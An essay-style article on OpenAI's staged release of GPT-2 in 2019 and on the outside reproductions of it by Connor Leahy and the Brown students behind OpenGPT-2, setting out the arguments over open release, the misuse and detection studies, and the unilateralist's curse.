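# Independent reproductions of withheld language models: the case for open release and the objections to it

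## GPT-2 and the idea of staged release

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a good one can write. Since 2019 several developers have announced a language model but withheld it or released it in stages because they feared misuse. Outside researchers have responded by rebuilding these models from public information, and some have put their copies online for anyone to download. They argue that open release lets more people do research, and that nobody can test a developer's claims of danger without the model itself. Critics reply that people do misuse released models and that each release adds to what misusers can do. The dispute goes back to GPT-2, which the American laboratory OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 and finished releasing nine months later.

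### Parameters, weights and ways to publish

GPT-2 learned from a single exercise: given all the earlier words in a text, predict the next one. The text came from 8 million web pages, 40 gigabytes in all, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model. (To get pages of decent quality, OpenAI took only those that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's points for approval.)

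The program contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At the start of training these have random values and the predictions are nonsense. The training procedure feeds in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. After enough repetitions the predictions become good, and the values at that point are the model's weights. People usually say "parameters" when counting the numbers and "weights" when referring to the values that can be copied. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. At four bytes each, they take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

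A user gives GPT-2 the opening of a text to continue. The program computes a probability for each possible next word, draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI said that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. The failures included repetition, sudden changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water.

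Researchers also score language models without reading their prose. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of words. Lower is better. A model that wavers evenly between ten candidates at every step has a perplexity of 10. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a word from a long passage, OpenAI reported 8.6 for GPT-2. The previous record was 99, and people manage about 1 to 2.

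A developer can describe a model like this publicly without releasing it. A paper can explain the method, but anyone who wants the model still has to collect the data, rent the computers and get the training to work. The developer can also offer gated access, keeping the weights on its own servers while users send text in and get text back. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, in 2020. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, studied GPT-3 through an API, a connection for other people's software, when OpenAI had published neither its code nor its weights. With gated access, the developer can monitor what users ask for, refuse some requests and cut people off.

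Once the weights are public, the developer loses all of that control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model in private. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text to change what it writes, and this costs far less than training a model from scratch. A developer who regrets an open release can take down the link but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

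### What OpenAI held back, and the reasoning

In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and sampling code. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model because it feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers have long debated what to publish, and hoped that machine learning researchers would begin a similar debate.

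OpenAI gave outsiders hundreds of raw samples to judge by, alongside hand-picked ones, and said how many tries each hand-picked one had taken. A commentary in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) judged that this disclosure, together with the released code, met the standard of other papers in the field. The raw samples showed how well the model wrote on prompts OpenAI had chosen. They gave little indication of what it would write for someone with bad intentions and time to adapt it, which was the question that mattered for misuse.

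OpenAI withheld GPT-2 even though it did not think it could keep the capability scarce. In the same post, it conceded that some researchers "have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It hoped to gain time by limiting which organisations could make a copy first, so that everybody else could discuss the implications in the interval. This argument could hold even if others eventually reproduced the model, but it assumed that the first few groups able to copy GPT-2 would be more careful than the general public and that people would put the months to good use.

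The February post had no timetable for the larger models. OpenAI first described a policy of "staged release" in an update that May. It would publish a family of models one at a time, from smallest to largest, and pause after each to see what happened. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's long report on the episode, gives the same rationale, that the time between releases lets the developer analyse risks and benefits as the models grow. The theory is that a larger model writes more coherently and is therefore more useful to a propagandist. If problems appear at one size, the developer can stop before releasing the next.

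OpenAI also treated the possibility of copying as a reason to publish. When it released its second model in May, it said that training something equally capable was already "well within the reach of many actors", and that this had informed its decision. The reasoning makes sense on its own terms, since withholding a model protects nobody if others already have its equivalent. Outsiders who reproduce a withheld model, or merely become able to, therefore shorten the developer's release schedule even if they publish nothing.

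### The first public dispute

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind models of this kind. The day after the announcement, he estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training), and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, assumed 80 GPUs for a month. A rented server with eight GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, or roughly $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000. Trial and error might double that. Alternatively, someone could buy eight GPUs and a machine to hold them for around $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

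These were guesses from public numbers, as Howard said, but they are enough to show whom withholding the model would stop. He expected it to take at least a couple of months before another organisation had a copy, and he thought the delay was worthwhile. In computer security, a person who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, because an attack on a flaw that nobody has prepared for (a "zero-day") can do enormous damage. Howard did not want to tell AI researchers that zero-days were fine. But the barrier was money, and the misuser he worried about most was a foreign government trying to swing an election, which could easily afford $100,000. Small organisations would be priced out, including those that might use the same tools to spot disinformation and counter it. Howard wrote that he did not know whether it was better to release the model and see misuse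 sooner, or to withhold it and have fewer defences and less understanding.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine *The Gradient* and a researcher at Stanford, argued for open release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout, so society has to restrict access to destructive technologies. But people who know that photographs can be doctored are harder to deceive. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because viewers trusted pictures, whereas Photoshop is now widely available and society remains largely intact. Zhang therefore thought the best defence against a deceptive technology was to make its power as widely known as possible, which open release does better than a research blog that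 only specialists read.

Zhang made two further arguments that recur in nearly every later case. The first was that researchers build on each other's models quickly when they do not have to rebuild them first. The second was that in a field with many broken promises, others need to be able to replicate a remarkable claim. He granted that people would believe this result because of OpenAI's reputation, but OpenAI had earned that reputation with earlier open work, and the next laboratory to say its work was too dangerous to show might be lying.

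Zhang's argument about the model itself was weaker. He pointed out that the well-known sample about English-speaking unicorns describes the animals as having one horn and then four, and he concluded that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. According to a correction at the end of his article, he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples, and the right ones were much closer to the hand-picked stories. But the distinction between deception and destruction does not depend on GPT-2 being bad. He accepted that a particularly dangerous deceptive technology might justify a short delay if OpenAI named a release date.

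In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in the same magazine, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman (2019) challenged the Photoshop comparison. He was less concerned with a single convincing lie than with astroturfing, the manufacture of fake popular support. Human astroturfing is slow and expensive, and cheaper campaigns repeat themselves, which is how people caught the flood of near-identical comments to the American telecoms regulator during the fight over net neutrality. A model that generates endless short, varied, plausible comments removes both problems. Public awareness helps much less with fake comments than with fake photographs, because knowing that half the comments on a page are fake does not tell a reader which half. People also use photographs mostly to support something said in words, so a public that doubts pictures can still rely on language. Zelikman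 asked what people would rely on once language was suspect too. He considered ending anonymity, trusting only people one knows, and writing at greater length, and found that each either had serious drawbacks or would work only temporarily.

Zelikman cited perplexity figures in reply to those who called GPT-2 nothing special. On LAMBADA, the improvement was more than tenfold. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48 without being trained specifically on it, against 18.3 for the best model that was. The WikiText comparison is less reliable than it looks because, as Zelikman noted, between 2 and 9 per cent of the WikiText data overlapped with GPT-2's training text.

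Yet Zelikman expected a copy to be online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and he agreed with Howard that large corporations and governments could make their own. He argued for withholding the model because of what the refusal might lead to, above all laws on how companies and states may use such systems. He proposed contracts that would let some non-profit institutions use the model for defined research. His position was closer to Zhang's than the titles of their articles suggest. Both expected copying and could accept a delay, though Zelikman would have wanted one only if he had thought that law and the field could settle the implications within a set time. Their main disagreement was over whether a forewarned public can cope with fake text, and in February 2019 neither had any data on that.

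### Four releases and some partners

OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months. It first reported that the two smallest had 117 million and 345 million parameters. It later said it had miscounted, and the correct figures are 124 million and 355 million. Older articles use the original figures for the same two models.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released or arranged at about the same time |
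|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Samples from all four sizes, a first detection baseline; partners receive the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models, the first version of the long report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and a detector for GPT-2's text |

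OpenAI gave its partners the unreleased models to study before the public had them, and it named four of these partners in its August post. Cornell University was to study how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was to study how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model.

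Other developers largely held back for a while, as OpenAI had hoped. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release at the full size. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, had chosen not to release a large model. So had researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who had built a similar system called GROVER. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, citing the sizes that others had released. These decisions are evidence that a norm was forming, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is. OpenAI named none of the groups that had replicated GPT-2 and described their systems as proprietary, and a company with a proprietary model has other reasons not to release it. The chipmaker NVIDIA had also trained a GPT-2 with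 8.3 billion parameters. By November other developers had released models larger than any GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was finishing its own staged release partly to give the field one complete example.

### What the waiting produced

The Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found news text from GPT-2. In the August figures, 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said in a footnote that a person had generated the samples and periodically picked out some to show, in imitation of a real disinformation operation. The 72 per cent therefore reflects a human and a model working together, which is probably the realistic threat, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

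A second study, which bore directly on the last release, compared model sizes. People gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. Solaiman and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, that each model had 200 respondents and that all the texts came from one news prompt. An experiment of that size can easily miss a small difference, and results from one prompt are weak evidence about other subjects. But if the 774-million model was already almost as convincing as the 1.5-billion model, then its release in August had already made public most of the ability to produce credible text that worried OpenAI, before OpenAI had this reason to think the last step harmless.

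*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) published the work in full as three experiments. Brundage worked at OpenAI and co-authored its May update, so this was a collaboration more than an outside check. The paper found that readers largely could not tell machine text from human text and that party loyalty affected what they found credible, but that reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. In an article for Brookings, the Cornell researchers added that readers could spot mistakes of grammar and fact and still think a story authentic, which is some evidence against Zhang. The research does not settle Zelikman's worry that fake consensus would become easy to produce, because OpenAI did not ask any of the four partners to study how much labour GPT-2 would save an astroturfer.

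Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether GPT-2 could be misused to write extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned it on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and OpenAI reported that the resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors performed poorly on this text, though they could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that someone was using a machine. The study showed that this misuse was possible. It could not establish whether any extremist group wanted to use GPT-2 this way, whether a group would gain by it over writing its own material, or whether the text would convince people familiar with real propaganda. An article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, later called the Middlebury work a much-needed first exploration that left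 the credibility of fine-tuned text unevaluated. Researchers tested that credibility in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* by showing specialists fake incel forum posts and fake paragraphs from ISIS magazines, and the specialists gave them high credibility scores.

OpenAI did its own research on detection. It trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector identified about 95 per cent of the text generated by the largest model. OpenAI said this was not accurate enough for a detector to work alone, and in August it had put the required accuracy at 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

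A detector needs such high accuracy because people write most text. Suppose that a machine writes one in a hundred posts on a forum, and that a detector classifies 95 per cent of both human and machine posts correctly. Among 10,000 posts, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts are human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, roughly nine in ten flagged posts would be fake. The 95 per cent figure also applied to GPT-2 as OpenAI had trained it. A forger can fine-tune the model or change how it samples words, and OpenAI had found that fine-tuning lowers the detector's accuracy.

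OpenAI gave detection as its reason for eventually publishing the full model. Text from larger models is harder to recognise, but training a detector on such text makes it more accurate and robust. OpenAI had already supplied text without the weights in May, releasing about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. But with only a fixed set of samples, outsiders could not fine-tune the model as a forger would and test whether their detectors still worked. The argument is reasonable, but it also applies to publishing the detector, which OpenAI acknowledged would help forgers practise evading detection too.

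OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is some evidence against the more alarmed predictions of February, but it is limited because for most of the period OpenAI had published nothing larger than the 355-million-parameter model, and the 774-million one had been out for less than three months. A capable state agency was also unlikely to have discussed its plans where OpenAI could read them. The finding supports releasing the next larger model better than it supports any general claim that such models are harmless, and it does not cover later misuse of open models. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that security through obscurity was no longer valid, and OpenAI conceded in its final post that motivated actors can replicate a language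 model even if it is never released. Students had by then done so more than once.

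## Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2, trained but not published

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced the earliest of these student copies on 6 June 2019. He had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size that OpenAI was still withholding, and planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. A week later he announced that someone had convinced him not to publish them. By then he had also learned that his copy was much worse than the original.

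### The training run

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He had never used a model of GPT-2's type or the chips he would train it on. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that the project took about 200 hours, most of them in April and May, in the university's computer lab with an old laptop.

Leahy started from the sampling code that OpenAI had released in February, which defines the structure of the network. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, reports an interview in which Leahy estimated that this code was about 80 per cent of what someone needs to copy the model. He had to write the rest, which loads the text and trains the model.

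OpenAI had described how it chose the web pages for GPT-2's training data but had not published the pages. Leahy took an existing list of suitable Reddit links, downloaded the pages, and extracted and cleaned the text. This cost about 500 euros in rented computing, according to the notes to his code, preserved on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. That was most of the 600 to 800 euros of his own money that he spent on the project. He did not share the collection, because it was huge and full of copyrighted material.

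The training itself cost him nothing. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and a programme named the TensorFlow Research Cloud lends them to researchers free of charge. Leahy first received some single TPUs and tried to link two of them. After hours of looking for his mistake, he found that Google had documented the feature he needed but never written it. The chips also had too little memory for a model of this size, and he told Shevlane that he had basically given up when the Google team wrote to ask for feedback. He mentioned that he was trying to make GPT-2 and would have needed a full "pod", a large group of TPUs wired together. Google lent him one. (He read the email during a lecture and almost fell off his chair.)

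The final run took around a week, on a pod that Leahy believed was more powerful than OpenAI's machine. He estimated that the computing was worth about $43,000, close to Jeremy Howard's guess of $50,000. Howard had assumed that whoever made the copy would have to pay for the computing, but Leahy did not have to.

OpenAI's paper left out many details of the training, and Leahy had to guess at four things in particular:

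- The optimiser is the rule that turns errors in prediction into changes to the parameters. Leahy understood that OpenAI had used one called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. For a model of this size, that means 12 gigabytes on top of the six for the weights. He could not fit this on his TPUs even at half the precision, so he used Adafactor, which saves memory by keeping summaries for whole rows and columns of parameters.
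- Dropout means switching off a random part of the network at each step of training, so that the model does not lean too heavily on any one part. Leahy did not know how much of it OpenAI had used, or where.
- The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers usually change it according to a schedule as training goes on, and he did not know OpenAI's schedule.
- The data pipeline cuts the text into pieces and feeds them to the model. Leahy guessed that OpenAI had glued texts together with a marker between them. He also added an idea of his own: 70 per cent of the time, his pipeline picked only texts of at least 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

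His web pages also differed from OpenAI's, because he used newer Reddit links and only one of the two programs OpenAI used to extract the text.

### His reasons for publishing

Leahy set out his case in *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, an essay of about 11,000 words that he posted alongside the technical account. In *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Wen writes that Leahy argued people should make the problem of machine-written fake news widely known, face it and look for solutions rather than sit and fear it. Hugh Zhang had made a similar argument in February. Leahy was also sceptical of relying on automatic detectors, because a reader who lets a machine decide what is genuine has only moved his trust from his own judgement to the machine.

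Leahy also had less lofty motives. He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a big company hoarding information out of greed. He saw himself as a "curious hacker" who distrusted authority, and OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 had given it a mystique that made copying it more exciting. He thought the warnings might have put off an established academic, but to him it was "much cooler to do something scary".

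Leahy was an undergraduate, which strengthened the case for release. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same with the same computing power. If so, OpenAI was keeping GPT-2 almost only from people without access to a lot of chips. The GROVER paper's lead author, Rowan Zellers, shared the post and said it reflected badly on staged release that even an undergraduate could reproduce the model. That conclusion depended on the copy being good, which nobody had yet checked.

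Leahy asked by email and on Twitter for objections to releasing his largest model, and later said he had read every one. He thought most of those who answered favoured release, but the critics included a Spanish website about pregnancy and motherhood. Leahy had already published his code and two smaller models. One of these was slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 that OpenAI had released in May, and was then the largest GPT-2 that anyone could download.

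### The scores

Leahy believed that he had reproduced GPT-2 because his model had the same number of parameters, similar training text and similar computing power behind it, and because its output looked about as good. Only the last of these concerns what the model can do, and it rested on his own impression. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), published on 13 June, gives perplexities that he obtained with OpenAI's help. Lower is better:

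| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Copy's score divided by GPT-2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
| LAMBADA (guessing a word from a long passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

Leahy's model did worse on LAMBADA than even the systems that GPT-2 had surpassed, the best of which had a perplexity of 99 (lower is better). He thought it was less dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which had been public since February.

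His first evaluation had missed this because of what he called rookie mistakes. He had let the training text and the test text mix, which inflates a model's score because it has already seen some of the answers. He had also used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he showed came from a version about halfway through training. He explained that he had become nervous when he realised what he seemed to have made, and had announced it without taking the time to test it.

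Nobody established why the model was so weak. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had not given the model enough data, and had probably missed some important optimiser settings. In June Leahy thought he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he wrote in later notes to his code that he still could not match GPT-2's performance, did not know why, and had been unable to find a bug. To find out which guess had caused the problem, he would have had to change his guesses one at a time and retrain the model each time, and each full run took a week on a borrowed pod.

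Leahy's copy, though poor, is evidence both for and against staged release. OpenAI had withheld its training code along with the weights, and the missing details mattered more than Leahy or his supporters had supposed. Having the right number of parameters and enough chips was not enough to reproduce GPT-2. On the other hand, Leahy, an undergraduate with no experience of such models, had completed a training run in under four months. Zellers expected that he would have done far better with another month and more money for data. People with more experience would presumably have needed fewer attempts, and Leahy's code was now available for them to correct.

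Leahy also suspected that someone could save computing by training his model further instead of starting from random weights, but he had not tried it. The saving would depend on whether the copy had only stopped training too early or had learned badly in a way that further training would first have to undo.

One of the main reasons people give for reproducing models is to provide a check on developers, but Leahy needed OpenAI's help to find out that he had not reproduced its model. If he had published the weights on the strength of his first evaluation, people might have tried them, found the writing poor and concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated, even though they were judging a different model.

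### How he changed his mind

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his essay, and by the next day he had talked by video for about an hour with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of the researchers behind GPT-2. Clark discussed misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, giving examples such as Russia's disinformation on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away thinking better of OpenAI and somewhat more worried about the harm a release could do, but he was still inclined to publish.

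Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which does theoretical work on building very capable AI safely and which Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris conceded most of Leahy's case. He did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, since a tool for generating "babbling text" mattered little compared with the AI systems that might come later. But he cared about how researchers would behave when those systems arrived, and he saw OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as an early attempt to set a good example. Leahy completely agreed, and on 13 June he published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, explaining that he would not release his model.

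Flattery alone doesn't seem to explain Leahy's change of mind, though some readers at the time thought it did. They pointed out that a student who felt like a nobody had suddenly had important people take him seriously. Respect probably made him more willing to listen, but the people at OpenAI had been just as respectful and had more standing with the public, and they had failed to persuade him. He also continued to defend most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself, which fits with his having encountered a new argument about something else.

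### The argument from norms

Set out in steps, the argument that persuaded him is this:

1. Releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm.
2. Developers will later build far more powerful systems, and releasing some of those too early could do great harm.
3. Developers will take the time to make such systems safe only if delay does not cost them too much, whether in ridicule or in ground lost to rivals.
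4. That cost depends on what researchers have come to expect of one another, and well-known early cases shape those expectations.
5. GPT-2 could become such a case, and anyone who publishes a copy over the developer's objection makes delay look foolish and pointless.

So Leahy should hold his copy back, even though the model is nearly harmless.

Most of the 2019 arguments for release do not address this one. Showing that GPT-2 writes badly, or that a forewarned public can cope with it, supports only the first premise. The fourth and fifth premises, which are about how habits form in a research field, are the ones that need defending.

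There is some evidence that other developers followed the example. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly held back models on grounds of risk in the following months. These included a 2.6-billion-parameter Google chatbot and a 17-billion-parameter Microsoft language model. An OpenAI employee told him that Microsoft withheld its model because of concern about generated text. Shevlane could not interview the researchers on these projects, so their reasons are partly guesswork, and a company may hold back a model to avoid bad press without agreeing that it is dangerous. Even so, a norm can work through fear of bad press. The same employee said that OpenAI had made so much noise about risk that it had become part of other developers' incentives.

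Leahy's own restraint is harder to credit with any of this. Two students at Brown University published a full-size copy in August, ten weeks after his announcement, and researchers at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model of their own in September. Neither group consulted OpenAI's policy team first. Shevlane attributes this to a company's ability to stop its researchers from publishing, which a university mostly lacks. At one large machine learning conference in 2020, the accepted papers came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half had only academic authors. If Leahy was right that most people with an undergraduate training in AI could attempt a copy, people outside the control of any conference or employer also had to follow the norm. An example can influence such people, as it influenced him, but a single person who ignores it can still publish a copy.

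Leahy's version of the norm was also very generous to developers. He wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns and not penalise anyone for having them, even if the concerns turned out to be wrong. Under that rule a laboratory could withhold a model for commercial reasons and claim to be worried about safety, which is the abuse Zhang had warned about. Zellers objected instead that withholding a model from researchers was the greater danger, because they could not prepare defences against it. Neither objection defeats the argument as Shlegeris made it. He argued for giving developers time, and they can take it while outside researchers study the model under some arrangement. But his argument leaves open how long developers should have and who should check that their concerns are sincere, which makes the norm easy to exploit.

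Other critics said that withholding the copy protected no one, because it was weaker than a model already available to everybody, and that the essay about responsibility was a graceful way out of an embarrassing failure. Leahy partly agreed. In a comment below his post, he called the decision "mostly symbolic" and said he wanted to signal cooperation in good faith. He added that he had at first thought he might as well upload the model and apologise, because the bad scores removed most of the safety concerns.

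An act can be symbolic and still support an argument about norms, because it is supposed to work by being seen. But Leahy gave up very little by withholding a poor model, so his decision is weak evidence of what he or anyone else would do with a good one, when withholding it would mean losing credit for real work. The argument would have had a better test if his model had scored well.

### The unilateralist's curse

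Leahy's position in early June is an example of a more general problem. Several groups could make a copy, and any one of them could undo the restraint of all the others by publishing it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which Shevlane cites among the works behind the concern with coordination between laboratories. Honest mistakes by well-meaning people about whether something is a good idea are enough to cause the problem, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

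A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that publishing a model would in fact do more harm than good, with a value of −1 on some scale. No group knows this. Each forms an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each publishes if its estimate is above zero. A group therefore publishes only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With $n$ groups whose errors are independent,

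$$P(\text{at least one publishes}) = 1 - \Phi(1)^n,$$

where $\Phi(1) \approx 0.841$ is the probability that one group's error is below +1. For five groups this gives $1 - 0.841^5 \approx 0.58$. Each group is as careful as before, but the model now comes out 58 per cent of the time, and with ten groups it would be 82 per cent.

Five is a realistic number, since OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The assumption of independence is less realistic. People who read the same papers and the same arguments on Twitter tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five groups made exactly the same error, the figure would fall back to 16 per cent. Any real case would lie somewhere between full independence and identical errors. The example also assumes that releasing GPT-2 had negative value, which nobody knew.

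One remedy is for each group to set a higher threshold for publishing. In the example, the overall risk would fall back to 16 per cent if each of the five groups published only when its estimate exceeded about 0.83. A better remedy is for the groups to pool their judgements. If they published only when at least three of the five voted in favour, the harmful release would happen about 3 per cent of the time, because three groups would have to make a large error in the same direction.

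Leahy announced his plan to release the weights in advance, giving his reasons, setting a date and asking people to show him where he was wrong. Some critics thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing a deadline in public, and that would have been more courteous. But Shlegeris, whose argument persuaded Leahy not to release the model, has confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the plan had not been public.

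The same arithmetic counts against leaving the decision to the developer. If publishing would do good, with a value of +1, a developer with the same unbiased error will wrongly refuse 16 per cent of the time, and if everybody else defers, nobody corrects the mistake. If the developer also profits from keeping the model to itself and unconsciously undervalues release by 1, it will wrongly refuse half the time. (A student who would enjoy the attention may overvalue release by just as much.) A vote among five unbiased groups would again be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. The curse therefore gave Leahy good reason to distrust his own judgement when others disagreed, but much less reason to trust OpenAI's.

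Delay has one advantage that the calculation leaves out, which is that it can be reversed. A developer that has wrongly withheld a model can publish it later, though the good it would have done in the meantime is lost. Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. This favours waiting when the judgements are close, as long as the wait ends. Leahy's ended in November, when OpenAI published the full GPT-2, and he then put his own inferior version online as well.

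## OpenGPT-2, the copy that two students published

In late August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen did what Leahy had decided against and published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they called OpenGPT-2. The two computer scientists, who had just been master's students together at Brown University, also put up a web page where anyone could try the model. OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model a few days earlier but withheld the full-size one until November, so OpenGPT-2 was the only publicly available GPT-2 of that size for more than two months.

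### How they built it

OpenAI had published neither its training text nor the details of how it cleaned that text, so the students had to assemble a substitute. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, the post that announced the model, describe these steps:

1. They took links from an archive of Reddit posts, kept those with more than three upvotes, and dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text.
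2. They removed Wikipedia pages, because several standard tests use Wikipedia and a model trained on it would already have seen some of the answers.
3. They extracted the text from each page and used a language classifier to keep only the English.
4. They removed near-duplicates. A program broke each document into short overlapping fragments and discarded documents whose similarity to another was above 0.5. (Comparing every pair among 8 million pages, the size of OpenAI's collection, would take about 32 trillion comparisons. The students used a form of hashing that groups documents likely to match, which avoids most of that work.)
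5. They dropped documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

The students published the result as a dataset called OpenWebText, which was similar to OpenAI's collection but not the same. Among 260,000 documents that OpenAI had released as samples, they found some as short as 40 tokens, which their own rule would have excluded.

Gokaslan and Cohen took their training code from GROVER, the fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. GROVER has the same design as GPT-2, and its largest version is the same size. They changed the code to train on plain text and left most of the settings alone. They avoided most of Leahy's guesswork about optimisers and learning rates because the GROVER team had already found settings that worked for a model this large. This is probably a large part of why they got further than he did, though nobody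 tested that.

The GROVER team published its code and smaller models, but gave the weights of the largest model only to researchers who applied. The students could still train and publish a model of the same size because they had the code.

Google lent the students computing power through the same programme that had helped Leahy. The students valued it at about $50,000 and noted that slower methods would cost much less.

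### The claim of similar perplexities

Gokaslan and colleagues sum up the copy's quality in one sentence, reporting "similar perplexities over most datasets" despite the differences in training text. The sentence leaves out which datasets these were, how close the scores were and how the copy did on the rest. Perplexity also depends on how the tester prepares the text, and the students had tried several times, without success, to ask OpenAI about its evaluation. Leahy had also believed his copy was about as good as the original until OpenAI helped him measure it.

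A later report on an amateur copy was more useful because readers could see how far the copy fell short and guess why. In *Part 1* (2020) of a series on training language models, a blogger who had copied the smallest GPT-2 on borrowed chips reported a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, compared with 17 for OpenAI's model. He added that his copy had trained for about an eighth as many steps.

Publishing the weights made up for some of the missing detail, since anyone who doubted the students could download the model and test it. They also printed a sample in which OpenGPT-2 continues a rant against recycling. The text starts by complaining that recycling wastes time and money, moves on to the harm that plastic does to the oceans, and ends by urging readers to join a recycling network. The prose is fluent but changes direction suddenly. OpenAI had reported the same fault in GPT-2, but one sample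 can't establish that the models were equally good.

### Does withholding fail if students can copy the model?

The students' first argument, about security, was that OpenAI's delay could protect people only if the model was hard to copy and copying it took specialist knowledge. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it, so they reasoned that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same.

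The students argued against a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. In February OpenAI had conceded that others could reproduce GPT-2, and it had hoped only for some time to discuss the implications. The students' copy appeared six months later, which is roughly the delay OpenAI wanted. Their argument counts against keeping the model secret permanently, but it shows at most that OpenAI's time had run out. OpenAI was already planning to release the full model within a few months.

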